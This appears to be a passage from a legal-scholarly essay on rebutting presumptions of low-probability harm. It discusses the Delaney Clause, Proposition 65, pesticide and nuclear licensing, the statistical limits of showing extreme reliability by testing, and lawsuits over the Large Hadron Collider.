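An affected party may accept that a danger is possible and argue that it is too improbable to matter. Four American regimes treat this argument differently. The Delaney Clause bans cancer-causing dyes however small the risk. California's Proposition 65, which requires warnings about toxic chemicals, exempts a business that proves the risk is below a fixed number. A former federal procedure for pesticides let manufacturers argue that a risk was insignificant but did not define "insignificant". Nuclear licensing rules let the builder of a facility ignore accidents whose yearly probability is below a set threshold.

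| Regime | Basic fact | What the affected party may prove | Deciding number | Example of an outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaney Clause | A dye causes cancer in people or animals | Only that the basic fact is false | None | Ban on dyes with estimated risks of 1 in 9 million and 1 in 19 billion |
| Proposition 65 | A business exposes people to a listed chemical | The exposure poses no significant risk | 1 extra cancer in 100,000 people over 70 years | Exemption for a maker of medical devices |
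| Pesticide presumption | A pesticide meets a listed criterion of risk | Exposure is too low for significant harm, the finding is wrong, or benefits outweigh risks | None | Ban on most uses of one pesticide, but not on citrus |
| Nuclear licensing | An opponent supports an accident scenario with evidence | The accident is too improbable, or its effects are harmless | 1 in a million per year | License approved after a second analysis |

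### The Delaney Clause

Congress barred cancer-causing food additives in 1958 and cancer-causing dyes in 1960, in provisions named after Representative James Delaney of New York. Under the 1960 provision, a dye that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finds to "induce cancer in man or animal" is legally unsafe, and the agency may not approve it. The basic fact can be a tumor in a rat that ate far more of the dye than any person would. From that fact, the law conclusively presumes that the dye is unsafe for people.

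In 1986 the FDA tried to add an exception. Two dyes used in cosmetics, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, had caused cancer in laboratory animals. A panel of government scientists, using cautious assumptions, put the lifetime cancer risk to people at no more than 1 in 19 billion for the orange dye and 1 in 9 million for the red one. The agency approved both and announced that it would treat any lifetime risk below one in a million the same way. It relied on the *de minimis* doctrine, the legal principle that trivial matters can be disregarded.

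Public Citizen, a consumer group, challenged the approvals in the D.C. Circuit and won. In *Public Citizen v. Young*, Judge Williams (1987) accepted the estimates and agreed that the risks were trivial. He noted that a person runs a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of cancer by eating one peanut with the permitted level of a mold toxin every 250 days, or by spending 17 hours a year in Denver, where cosmic radiation is stronger. The red dye posed a risk of one in nine million. The orange dye posed a risk of one in 19 billion, well below the one-in-a-billion risk that Justice Stevens had called clearly insignificant in the *Benzene* case. The court still held, "with some reluctance", that the clause had no exception for tiny risks.

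Williams relied on the wording and history of the statute. Congress had told the FDA to weigh exposure and several other factors for hazards other than cancer, but the ban for cancer followed automatically from the finding. Arthur Flemming, the health secretary in 1960, had testified that nobody knew how to set a safe dose of a carcinogen, and that officials would ask Congress for more discretion if the science improved. Some scientists had proposed letting the agency permit minute amounts that were probably harmless, but the House committee refused. Several members also thought the public could easily do without a dye, and Delaney said that colors had no value "except so-called eye appeal".

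These were respectable reasons for a conclusive presumption. An agency can't apply an exception for small risks if nobody can estimate them, and the public loses little when a shade of lipstick is banned. By 1986, however, scientists were making such estimates routinely. Williams also pointed out that a rule that ignores probability can increase the total risk, a drawback that nobody seems to have mentioned to Congress. Because dyes that were toxic in other ways faced a more flexible standard, a manufacturer could replace a dye that carried a 1-in-20-million risk of cancer with one that carried a 1-in-10-million risk of some other harm.

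A manufacturer may still contest the basic fact. In the Sixth Circuit's *Scott v. Food and Drug Administration* (1984), the challenger objected that Green No. 5 contained traces of an impurity that caused cancer in animals. The court upheld the FDA's approval because the dye as a whole had not caused cancer in tests. In *Public Citizen*, the FDA also tried to contest the basic fact, arguing that a dye with a trivial human risk does not "induce cancer" in the legal sense, but the judges saw this as the rejected exception in another form.

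The FDA applied the clause again in January 2025, to Red No. 3, a dye used in foods and swallowed medicines. Two studies published in 1987 had found thyroid tumors in male rats given high doses. According to the agency's order in the Federal Register (2025), the dye raises a thyroid-stimulating hormone in those rats, and rodents are much more sensitive to such changes than people. Researchers had found no cancer from the dye in mice, gerbils, dogs or female rats, and no consistent effect on hormones in people. The highest estimated human intake was 0.25 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day, while male rats showed no relevant hormonal effect at 35.8 milligrams. The order gives the margin as 210-fold, although the ratio of these two figures is about 143.

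The FDA concluded that the dye met its ordinary safety standard, a "reasonable certainty of no harm", but still revoked the approvals. The FDA (2025) stated that the mechanism by which the dye causes cancer in male rats does not occur in humans. This goes further than *Public Citizen*, in which the agency had assumed some human risk. Manufacturers must stop using the dye in food by January 15, 2027, and in swallowed medicines by January 18, 2028.

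The clause did not protect consumers consistently either. The FDA ended the use of Red No. 3 in cosmetics in 1990 because of the same rat tumors, but it left the food approvals in place until consumer groups petitioned in 2022. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, the lead petitioner, complains of the delay of more than 30 years in *FDA moves to eliminate carcinogenic Red 3 from foods*. The conclusive presumption dictated the result, but in practice the agency still controlled when to act.

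Congress has softened the Delaney rules more than once. In 1962 it exempted carcinogenic ingredients in animal feed that leave no detectable residue in food, and in 1977 it blocked the FDA's planned ban on the sweetener saccharin. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the food additive clause applied just as strictly to pesticide residues in processed food, but in 1996 Congress moved those residues to the "reasonable certainty of no harm" standard. Congress has kept the strict rule for dyes in human food, medicines and cosmetics.

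### Proposition 65

Under Proposition 65, which California voters adopted in 1986, the state lists chemicals known to cause cancer or reproductive harm, and a business must warn people before knowingly exposing them to one. Both prosecutors and private groups can sue businesses that fail to warn. Under the California Code (2018), a business needs no cancer warning if it can show that lifetime exposure at the level in question poses "no significant risk". The business bears the burden of persuasion, as Morgan would have wanted, and its evidence must be comparable in scientific quality to the evidence behind the listing.

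The state's Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment (OEHHA) maintains the list. OEHHA's *Proposition 65 in Plain Language* defines the "no significant risk level" as the exposure that would cause no more than one extra case of cancer among 100,000 people exposed for 70 years. The FDA's estimate of the cancer risk in *Public Citizen* was 190,000 times below that threshold for the orange dye and 90 times below it for the red one. If a California court accepted those estimates, neither dye would need a cancer warning, yet federal law bans both.

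To use the exemption, a business has to turn this probability into a dose. Scientists usually assume that at low doses the risk rises in proportion to the dose:

risk = potency × daily dose per kilogram of body weight

Suppose a chemical has a potency of 0.1 per milligram per kilogram per day. A lifetime risk of 1 in 100,000 then corresponds to 0.0001 milligrams per kilogram per day, or 7 micrograms a day for a 70-kilogram adult. If a sauce contains half a microgram of the chemical per gram, a person who eats 10 grams a day takes in 5 micrograms. The risk is about 0.7 in 100,000, so the manufacturer is exempt from giving a warning. At 20 grams a day, the intake is 10 micrograms, the risk is about 1.4 in 100,000, and the exemption doesn't apply. But if consumers eat 20 grams only twice a week, their average intake is about 3 micrograms a day, and the exemption applies.

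The result can therefore depend on assumptions about how people eat. Farella Braun + Martel's *Court Of Appeal Upholds "Safe Harbor" Exemption From Prop 65 Warnings* describes a case in which food companies used the parallel exemption for reproductive harm to avoid warnings about lead in fruit products. Their experts had averaged consumers' exposure over several days. OEHHA has published an official level for many chemicals, so a business only has to estimate exposure. OEHHA's *What if there is no safe harbor level?* explains that when a chemical has no official level, the business has to warn or work out its own.

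A business that offers no figures loses, even if its opponent has none either. In the California Court of Appeal case *Consumer Cause, Inc. v. Smilecare*, a group sued a dental company over mercury in fillings and admitted that it had no evidence of exposure high enough to require a warning. The company asked for judgment based on that admission. Ceniceros (2001) reports in *Summary Judgement For Proposition 65 Defendants Remains Difficult* that the court held that the company still had to prove its exemption.

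But a business can win if it has good evidence about the mechanism of harm. Baxter, a maker of intravenous bags and tubing, used a plasticizer that causes liver tumors in rats and mice. It argued that the process that causes those tumors works differently in people. In *Baxter Healthcare v. Denton* (2004), the California Court of Appeal upheld a judgment that the company had shown no significant risk of human cancer. The same kind of evidence failed for Red No. 3 because the Delaney Clause depends on whether any animal got cancer, while the California exemption depends on the risk to people.

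Businesses have recently also used the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech, to avoid the warnings. The National Agricultural Law Center's *Prop 65 What Happens in California Isn't Staying in California* (2023) traces one dispute to 2015, when the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified glyphosate, the main ingredient of the weedkiller Roundup, as a probable human carcinogen. California listed it under Prop 65, and farm groups and its manufacturer, Monsanto, sued in 2017. The cancer agency had assessed whether glyphosate can cause cancer at some dose. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), among other regulators, considered it unlikely to cause cancer in people. In November 2023 the federal appeals court for the western states ruled two to one that California could not require the warning. The majority held that the warning was not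 "purely factual and uncontroversial", even after the state reworded it to mention the disagreement.

The dispute over acrylamide followed a similar course. This chemical forms when people fry, roast or bake starchy foods. It causes cancer in laboratory animals, but dietary studies have not established that it does so in humans. In 2022 the same appeals court upheld an order that temporarily blocked new lawsuits over acrylamide in food. In May 2025 a federal judge in Sacramento ruled that the acrylamide warning for food violated the First Amendment and barred its enforcement.

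These rulings partly reverse the burden of proof. The statute requires each business to prove that its own product poses little risk, but under the First Amendment the state must justify the warning, and if it fails, every seller benefits. This helps businesses most when scientists disagree about whether a chemical causes human cancer at all. It would not help the manufacturer of a banned dye, because a ban does not compel speech.

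### The pesticide presumption

In 1975 the EPA introduced a procedure called Rebuttable Presumption Against Registration for deciding which pesticides needed a closer look. Nobody may sell a pesticide in the United States without registering it, and the EPA may refuse or cancel a registration if the product causes "unreasonable adverse effects on the environment", a test that also takes the product's benefits into account.

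A pesticide triggered the presumption if evidence showed that it exceeded fixed levels of acute toxicity, caused tumors in people or laboratory mammals, or caused genetic mutations in a set of tests. Likely deaths among endangered species or the lack of an emergency treatment for poisoning also triggered it. The EPA then published a notice, and the manufacturer had 45 days to respond, with a possible extension of 60 days.

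The manufacturer could argue that the EPA was wrong to find that the pesticide met the criterion. It could also accept the finding and show that people and wildlife would not be exposed to enough of the product to suffer significant harm. If both arguments failed, it could still try to show that the benefits outweighed the risks. No rule stated what probability of cancer counted as significant, so a manufacturer with a low estimate could not know in advance whether it was low enough.

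Growers sprayed chlorobenzilate on citrus trees to kill mites. In 1976 the EPA issued a presumption against it because of tumors in mice. In 1979 the agency moved to ban most uses but let growers in four states continue to spray citrus, with new precautions for workers. It judged that the benefits for this crop were worth the risk, though it did not find the risk negligible.

The procedure's cancer trigger did not depend on exposure, so a positive animal study could require the EPA to presume danger before examining how much of the pesticide reached people. Congress tightened the trigger in 1978 by requiring "a validated test or other significant evidence raising prudent concerns" before the agency could begin such a public review. The procedure was also slow, and Congress's auditors criticized the delays in 1980.

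In 1985 the EPA replaced the presumption with a procedure called Special Review, under which it considers likely exposure before starting a review. The old trigger treated any evidence of a hazard as a reason to presume danger, and the EPA dropped it largely because too much of the real inquiry came afterward. The new name also no longer implied that the agency had already judged the product dangerous. EPA regulations describe a notice of Special Review as a determination that a use "may pose significant risks". Under EPA's *40 CFR Part 154*, however, whoever wants the pesticide registered still bears the burden of persuasion. According to EPA's *Special Review Process*, the agency has reviewed more than 100 pesticides under the procedure since the 1970s.

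### Private Fuel Storage

In 1997 a consortium of electric utilities called Private Fuel Storage applied to keep spent nuclear fuel on the Skull Valley Goshute reservation, about 50 miles southwest of Salt Lake City. It planned to use 4,000 concrete and steel casks, each nearly 20 feet high. F-16 fighter jets flew down the valley on their way to a training range, and the State of Utah objected that one might crash into the casks.

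The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires an applicant to design a facility against every "credible" accident. The applicant can avoid this duty by proving that an accident is too improbable to count as credible or that it would be harmless. The rule is not formally a presumption, but it works like one once an opponent puts forward a supported scenario, because the applicant bears the burden of persuasion. Utah did not meet even this light requirement on commercial flights, and the licensing board dismissed that concern because the state's expert offered no concrete analysis to answer the applicant's figures.

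The NRC treated a reactor accident as credible if its probability was at least one in ten million per year. In 2001 it chose a threshold of one in a million for Private Fuel Storage, reasoning that an accident at a storage cask would do less damage than one at a reactor. This choice probably decided the case, since the applicant appeared ready to concede under the reactor threshold.

The Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Partial Initial Decision* (2003) followed a trial in which the parties argued over a standard NRC formula for the yearly probability of a crash:

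P = C × N × A / w

C is the aircraft's crash rate per mile flown, N is the number of flights per year, A is the site's effective area in square miles, and w is the airway's width in miles. Suppose, for illustration, that F-16s crash 2.7 times per 100 million miles, that 7,000 a year use an airway six miles wide, and that the site's effective area is 0.13 square miles. The probability is then about 4.1 in a million per year, close to the board's finding of somewhat over four in a million.

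The applicant expected the standard formula to give too high a result, and proposed an extra factor for pilots who steer away from the site before ejecting. Three former senior Air Force officers testified that a pilot in trouble would still control the plane 90 percent of the time and, when in control, would avoid the casks 95 percent of the time. Pilots would therefore avoid the casks in 85.5 percent of the crashes in the formula, leaving 14.5 percent. That would have reduced the illustrative 4.1 in a million to about 0.6 in a million, well below the threshold.

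Utah replied that nobody could add a factor to the formula, and that the evidence did not support these percentages anyway. Its own expert, a former F-16 pilot, pointed to accidents in which pilots had ignored their training. The board was willing to consider a new factor but found too little evidence for the proposed value. It also rejected the NRC staff's suggestion that the threshold was flexible enough for the project to pass anyway. The applicant had lost, but it could still try to show that a crash would be harmless.

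The applicant returned with an analysis of what would happen if a plane hit a cask. After 16 days of closed hearings, the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Memorandum* (2005) announced a two-to-one decision in the applicant's favor. The majority used tests and computer simulations to find a combination of speed and angle up to which a crashing F-16 would not break open the steel canister that holds the fuel. Records of earlier F-16 crashes indicated that more than 80 percent of accidental crashes into the site would be no more severe than that. This left less than a fifth of the original risk, so the probability of a breach was slightly under one in a million per year.

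The margin was narrow. If only 75 percent of crashes had fallen within the safe range, the applicant would have lost, because a quarter of more than four in a million is still more than one in a million. Several uncounted factors reassured the majority. For example, a plane might hit a cask off-center or lose force by skidding into it, and a few pilots might steer away. Judge Lam dissented because of gaps in the crash data, in the statistical methods used to extend the data, and in the knowledge of how stainless steel behaves when it deforms. The number of flights could also change. NRC staff had counted 3,871 through the valley in fiscal year 1998 and 5,757 two years later, and another increase of that size would probably have pushed the result back over the threshold.

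In a statement on Vote Smart, Senator Orrin Hatch of Utah complained that the outcome had changed after one of the three judges was replaced, though "all the facts remained the same". The evidence had also changed, however, because the first trial had not examined whether a crash would break a canister. The NRC (2005) rejected Utah's final appeals that September and authorized the license by three votes to one. Nobody ever built the facility, because the Interior Department refused in 2006 to approve the lease and the transport route.

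### A number, a method and a defined harm

Businesses under Proposition 65 and the applicant in Skull Valley knew in advance how small the risk had to be. A pesticide manufacturer had to guess, and a dye manufacturer's estimate was legally irrelevant. But a threshold for negligible risk is a policy choice, and similar-looking thresholds can measure different things. The FDA's one in a million was one person's risk of cancer over a lifetime. The NRC's one in a million was the annual chance of an accident at one site, or 1 in 50,000 over 20 years. California's 1 in 100,000 is one person's risk of cancer over 70 years, or about 1 in 7 million per year. Yet if all 39 million Californians were exposed at that level, about 390 would get cancer as a result over those 70 years. Before a court borrows a threshold from another field, it has to check whose risk the number measures, what the harm is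 and how long the exposure lasts.

A probability estimate is useful only if the parties broadly agree on how to calculate it. In Skull Valley, they disputed the crash rate, the number of flights and the width of the airway but not the basic formula, so the board could resolve the dispute with evidence. The pilot-avoidance factor failed because its value relied mainly on expert opinion about how pilots would behave. An agreed method can still be inaccurate. No practical study could detect one extra cancer in 100,000 people, so Proposition 65 calculations depend on a convention for extrapolating from higher doses. An error in that convention matters most when the result is close to the threshold.

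The harm also has to be specific enough to estimate. The applicant in Skull Valley had to address one event, an accidental crash that broke open a canister. Although the trials took place after September 11, 2001, the NRC excluded deliberate attacks because it deals with terrorism outside its licensing hearings. Analysts can count past F-16 accidents, but they have no comparable record of suicide attacks on fuel casks. The narrow definition made rebuttal possible, but the applicant proved less than a worried resident of Utah might have wanted.

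No F-16 had ever hit a spent-fuel cask, and nobody had seen a person get cancer from Orange No. 17. Analysts could still estimate the probability of these harms from records of earlier crashes, steel tests, and tumors in rats. When a harm is purely hypothetical, the affected party has no comparable records from which to calculate a probability, so it cannot show that the probability falls below even a generous threshold.

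## Evidence about a harm that has never happened

Someone rebutting a presumption about a harm that has never happened has no crashes or tumors to count, but may be able to show that the activity has gone on for years without causing the harm, or offer a scientific argument that it never will. A clean record proves less than people tend to assume, especially about rare disasters. A scientific argument can support a much lower probability of harm than a clean record can, but only if the argument is sound.

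### The rule of three

Suppose that an activity has the same probability p of causing the harm every time someone does it, and that one trial doesn't affect the next. The chance of getting through n trials without harm is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a long clean run would take surprising luck. Statisticians usually count a result as surprising when it had less than a 5 percent chance of happening, so the largest p that still fits the record solves

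(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so np is about 3 and

p ≈ 3/n

The rule of three says that after n independent trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. With 300 clean trials the bound is about 1 percent, and lowering it to one in a million takes about three million clean trials. If the builder of the fuel store in Skull Valley had had to prove from experience alone that its risk was below one in a million per year, it would have needed about three million years of operation without a broken canister.

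The rule gives only an upper bound. After 300 clean trials, the true rate could be just under 1 percent, one in a billion or zero, and the record alone can't show which. How much the record helps in court therefore depends on the burden the company bears. A company with 300 clean trials has certainly produced some evidence, which may be all it needs under Thayer's theory. Under Morgan's theory, it has to convince the court that the risk is below the legal threshold. If that threshold is one in a million, the company has a ten-thousandth of the trials it needs.

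The derivation also assumes that the trials are independent and that they resemble real use. A carmaker that tests one set of brakes 300 times on a dry track learns very little about how worn brakes perform on ice. Tests of AI models have the same problem. The tester must also be able to notice a failure when it happens, which is hard when the harm takes decades to appear. A factory could have used benzene for five years with a perfect safety record while its workers were developing leukemia.

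### Why testing cannot establish extreme reliability

Engineers ran into these limits when computers took over safety-critical work in aircraft, trains and power plants. A common requirement for airliners was fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, but it exempted software faults. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) considered it unreasonable to exempt software from such targets. They also pointed out that the requirement is less extreme than it sounds, since 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure.

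They then worked out what failure-free testing can prove about a program when the tester starts out knowing nothing else about it. If the program has run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and about one chance in 1,000 of lasting another million. To have an even chance of lasting a billion more hours, it would first have to run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without failing. The formula behind these figures depends on a debatable way of representing complete ignorance, but Littlewood and Strigini note that conventional statistics generally gives answers within a factor of ten of the formula's.

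A tester who already has good reasons to trust the program can be more confident, but then the testing adds almost nothing to that confidence. In one of their examples, engineers want to show that a program has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, but they can run only 1,000 hours of tests. They can reach that conclusion only if they more or less believed it beforehand.

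As testing continues, repairing the faults it reveals improves reliability less and less. In data from one command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure rose by a factor of 3.6 between the 40th and the 130th failure, while total testing time rose by a factor of almost 12. Faults that often cause failures show up early, leaving those that rarely do. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so the old version's clean record does not strictly apply to the new one.

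Steel is easier to certify than software for a related reason. If a canister survives an impact at one speed, engineers can infer that it will probably survive a slower one. They can't build the same kind of safety margin into a program, because it may handle a million inputs correctly and then fail on one that looks almost identical to them. Software can also fail after a long record of good service. The Bell telephone switches in the United States had reportedly met a target of no more than three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage on January 15, 1990.

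In a 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a flight-control program with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running a single copy could expect to wait more than 1.1 million years for its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they could still expect to wait 114 years, and one failure would be too few for a reliable estimate.

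Many engineers hoped to avoid the problem with redundancy. Three teams write separate versions of a program, and the computer follows the majority. If each version gives a wrong answer to one input in a million, and the versions fail independently, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But nobody can establish by testing that the versions are that independent. Butler and Finelli imagined versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, the system fails about 3 times in 10 billion hours. If they instead failed together once in 10 million hours, the system would fail more than 300 times as often, and a century of testing would most likely show no system failure. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. One likely reason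 is that different programmers find the same inputs difficult.

There are exceptions. Butler and Finelli calculated that a program that receives only one input a day, but can be tested on ten inputs a second, would need about 16 months of testing to reach the same standard, though they doubted that many real systems of this kind could be tested so quickly. Ashmore (2014) argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, though unlikely to be practical in every one. A record can generally support a small probability when realistic trials are easy to run and nobody gets hurt if one fails, but trials of a possible catastrophe meet neither condition.

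Regulators have mostly asked for something other than statistical proof of extreme reliability. Under British nuclear guidelines of the time, no one could assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed a lower failure rate had to add separate protection. Demonstrating a rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, which is demanding but possible. The certification guidance for airliner software set no numerical target for software errors and relied on good development practice. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but includes a caution that extreme reliability is hard to demonstrate that way.

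### Survival as evidence

Humans have survived for at least 200,000 years, so the rule of three would put the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes below about 1 in 67,000. This bound doesn't cover the risk from machines that have existed for ten years, because they were present for almost none of those 200,000 years.

Even for natural risks, the inference is open to dispute. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes an objection that Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom raised in 2005. If planets were often destroyed, anyone alive would still be on one that had survived. People would therefore see an unbroken record in a dangerous universe as well as a safe one, so on this view they can't use the record to tell which they live in.

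Philosophers often answer such arguments with the example of a prisoner who survives a firing squad of 50 marksmen. He can reasonably conclude that they meant to miss, even though he could not have observed any other outcome. By the same reasoning, human survival is evidence of safety because it was more likely if the danger was small. The disagreement is about whether an observer should treat her own existence as evidence or as a precondition for having any evidence. A court is unlikely to settle that, and a party that relies on human survival alone should expect the objection.

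### The cosmic-ray argument

The best-known scientific argument about an unprecedented catastrophe concerns the Large Hadron Collider, which CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, built near Geneva to smash protons together at almost the speed of light. Before it started up in 2008, critics feared that the collisions might destroy the Earth by creating a tiny black hole that would grow by swallowing the matter around it, or a "strangelet", a clump of hypothetical matter that would convert ordinary atoms into more of itself. Some also worried that space as we know it is unstable, and that a violent enough collision could start a collapse that would spread at the speed of light.

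Physicists replied that the same kind of collision has been happening in nature for billions of years. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, constantly hit the Earth, the Moon and the stars, many with much more energy than the collider can produce. Since the Moon and the stars are still there, the collisions appear to be harmless. Piet Hut and Martin Rees first used this argument in 1983, about whether particle collisions could make space collapse.

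This is in effect a clean record over an enormous number of trials. Physicists estimate that the Earth alone has had as many such collisions as about a million collider programs would produce. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of about three in a million for each program, which is not very reassuring when the harm is the death of everyone. Counting collisions in stars as well makes the bound far smaller. For black holes and strangelets, it also largely avoids the dispute about survival, since people could be alive to notice distant stars disappearing.

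The argument is weakest in assuming that natural collisions resemble artificial ones. A cosmic ray hits something standing still, so whatever the collision creates keeps moving fast and may pass straight through a planet. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, and the products can be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to capture them. In 1999, Arnon Dar and colleagues addressed this problem for strangelets and an earlier machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven, New York, by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in open space. Magnetic fields would slow any strangelets these collisions produced, and newly forming stars would absorb them. Dangerous strangelets would then make stars explode more often than astronomers observe. The team put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation.

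In 2008, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments about the risk from black holes made in a particle collider. Several physical theories imply that such a black hole would evaporate almost at once. If it didn't, it would probably keep an electric charge, and charged black holes created by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth long ago. If black holes were both stable and neutral, they would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it or already have destroyed certain very dense stars that astronomers can see are old. Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was no significant risk, but they gave no probability.

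The physicists attacked the steps by which a collider could destroy the Earth, using the kind of evidence that the court in *Pfizer* asked for. In that case, the Council of the EU had to use such evidence for the opposite purpose, to support the steps by which an antibiotic could harm patients.

### When the safety argument may be wrong

Ord and colleagues saw a problem with any such argument, however good. A report that puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion really gives the risk *if the report is right*. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. The full probability is then

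P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

The term P(X|A) is the report's own figure. P(not A) is the chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and P(X|not A) is the risk of catastrophe if it does. Suppose that the report's figure is one in a billion, that the argument has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and that the risk if it is flawed is 1 in 10,000. Then

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.0001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000000101

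The total is about one in 10 million, or roughly 100 times the report's stated figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error, so making the stated figure smaller would barely change the total. In *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the legal scholar Eric Johnson recalls that Mangano once spoke of a black-hole risk below 1 in 10⁴⁰. With that figure in the first term, the total would still be about one in 10 million.

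The table shows how the total changes with the two assumptions about error. In every row, the report's own figure is one in a billion. The last column multiplies the total by the 6.5 billion people alive when Ord and colleagues wrote.

| Chance the argument is flawed | Risk if it is flawed | Total risk | Multiple of stated risk | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 2 in a billion | 2 | 13 |
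| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 101 | 656 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1,001 | 6,506 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million | 1,001 | 6,506 |

Ord and colleagues used the third row as their example. They argued that an argument can fail in its background theory, in the model that applies the theory to the case, or in the calculations. The model failed in 1954, when American weapons designers expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons. They understood the theory, but their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons. Fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old failed because of its background theory, since nobody yet knew about radioactive heating.

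"Probing the Improbable" uses a statistical study of biomedical papers to estimate P(not A), the probability that a risk argument is unsound. The study estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal faced as much scrutiny as the leading ones. "Probing the Improbable" also counts about 30 steps in the 1999 strangelet analysis. Even if each step had only a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent, more than a million times the risk that the analysis reported.

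These figures are only loosely relevant. Physicists writing about the end of the world can expect hostile readers, so a retraction rate for medical papers is a crude guide to how often they make errors. More importantly, most errors leave the conclusion standing. This happened in the Brookhaven case, which Ord and colleagues use as their main example of a flawed safety argument. The collider had been running for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that the argument from cosmic rays ignored how survival limits what observers can see. Their corrected estimate still put the risk below one in a trillion per year, lower than the 1999 figure for strangelets.

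The hardest term to estimate is P(X|not A), the probability of the harm if the safety argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues admit that "we really have very little idea" of its value. They asked how small it would have to be for the Large Hadron Collider to be acceptable. If society would tolerate at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety argument had only a 1-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability would have to be below 0.15 percent. They thought nobody should assume a figure that low without an argument for it, and called for further analysis by a group with expertise beyond physics.

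A physicist might well answer that 0.15 percent is absurdly high, because a mistake in one step of a safety report doesn't make planets collapse. Neither side can measure the number. The formula shows where the hypothetical part of the risk lies but doesn't estimate it. Under a legal threshold slightly below one in a million, the second row of the table would pass and the third would fail. The rows differ only in the assumed risk if there is a flaw, which is 1 in 10,000 in the second and 1 in 1,000 in the third.

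A party can reduce P(not A) by adding arguments that don't depend on the first. If three arguments each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and their flaws are independent, the chance that all three are flawed is one in a billion. Butler and Finelli distrusted this same multiplication in software. Giddings and Mangano's three layers make the case considerably stronger, but multiplying their error rates would be unjustified because the layers come from the same two authors and share much of their background physics.

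### The collider in court

In March 2008 Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner sued CERN and several American defendants, including the Department of Energy, to stop the collider. They argued that the government should have complied with a federal law that requires an environmental impact statement for "major Federal actions". They also relied on the European precautionary principle, which the judge rejected as not part of American law.

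In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), Judge Helen Gillmor of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the case without deciding whether the Large Hadron Collider was safe. The United States had paid $531 million of the $5.84 billion construction cost, a little over 9 percent, and had no vote on CERN's council. Gillmor held that this role was too small to count as a major federal action under the National Environmental Policy Act, so the court had no jurisdiction. She called the scientific dispute an "extremely complex debate" and wrote that Congress had not passed the act to bring that debate into federal court.

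The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit decided the appeal in *Luis Sancho v. US Department of Energy* (2010). It held that Wagner lacked standing, the right to bring a case, which requires a credible threat of injury. He had alleged at most "potential adverse consequences", and a speculative fear of future harm was not enough. An order against the American government would not have stopped CERN anyway. The decision does not bind later courts.

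A German woman living in Zurich had meanwhile asked the courts in Germany, a member state of CERN, to make the government intervene. She wanted the collider to run only at energies that older machines had already used, until someone had refuted the warnings empirically. After losing in the lower courts, she went to the constitutional court. The Bundesverfassungsgericht (2010) did not require her to wait for the main proceedings to finish, partly because the harm would be irreversible if she turned out to be right. It then rejected her complaint as inadmissible.

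Its reasoning is more useful than the American decisions because it sets out what a government must do about an unprecedented harm. The greater the possible harm to life, the lower the probability that obliges the state to act. An apocalyptic outcome of a scientific project must be "practically excluded" according to the current state of science and technology. Officials must also use the available sources of knowledge and carry out an expert risk analysis. But citizens have no right to have every conceivable risk excluded, and everyone has to bear the doubt that remains beyond the limits of human knowledge.

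The complainant had to give a coherent account of the danger first, and she failed because she could not. The news report *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010) quotes the court as saying that she could not explain "how her fears would come about". Even the scientists on her side claimed only that nobody had yet disproved their theoretical models. The Bundesverfassungsgericht held that the lack of a disproof does not create an objective doubt. If it did, the state could not tell serious warnings from irrelevant prophecies, and experiments in nuclear physics would become impossible.

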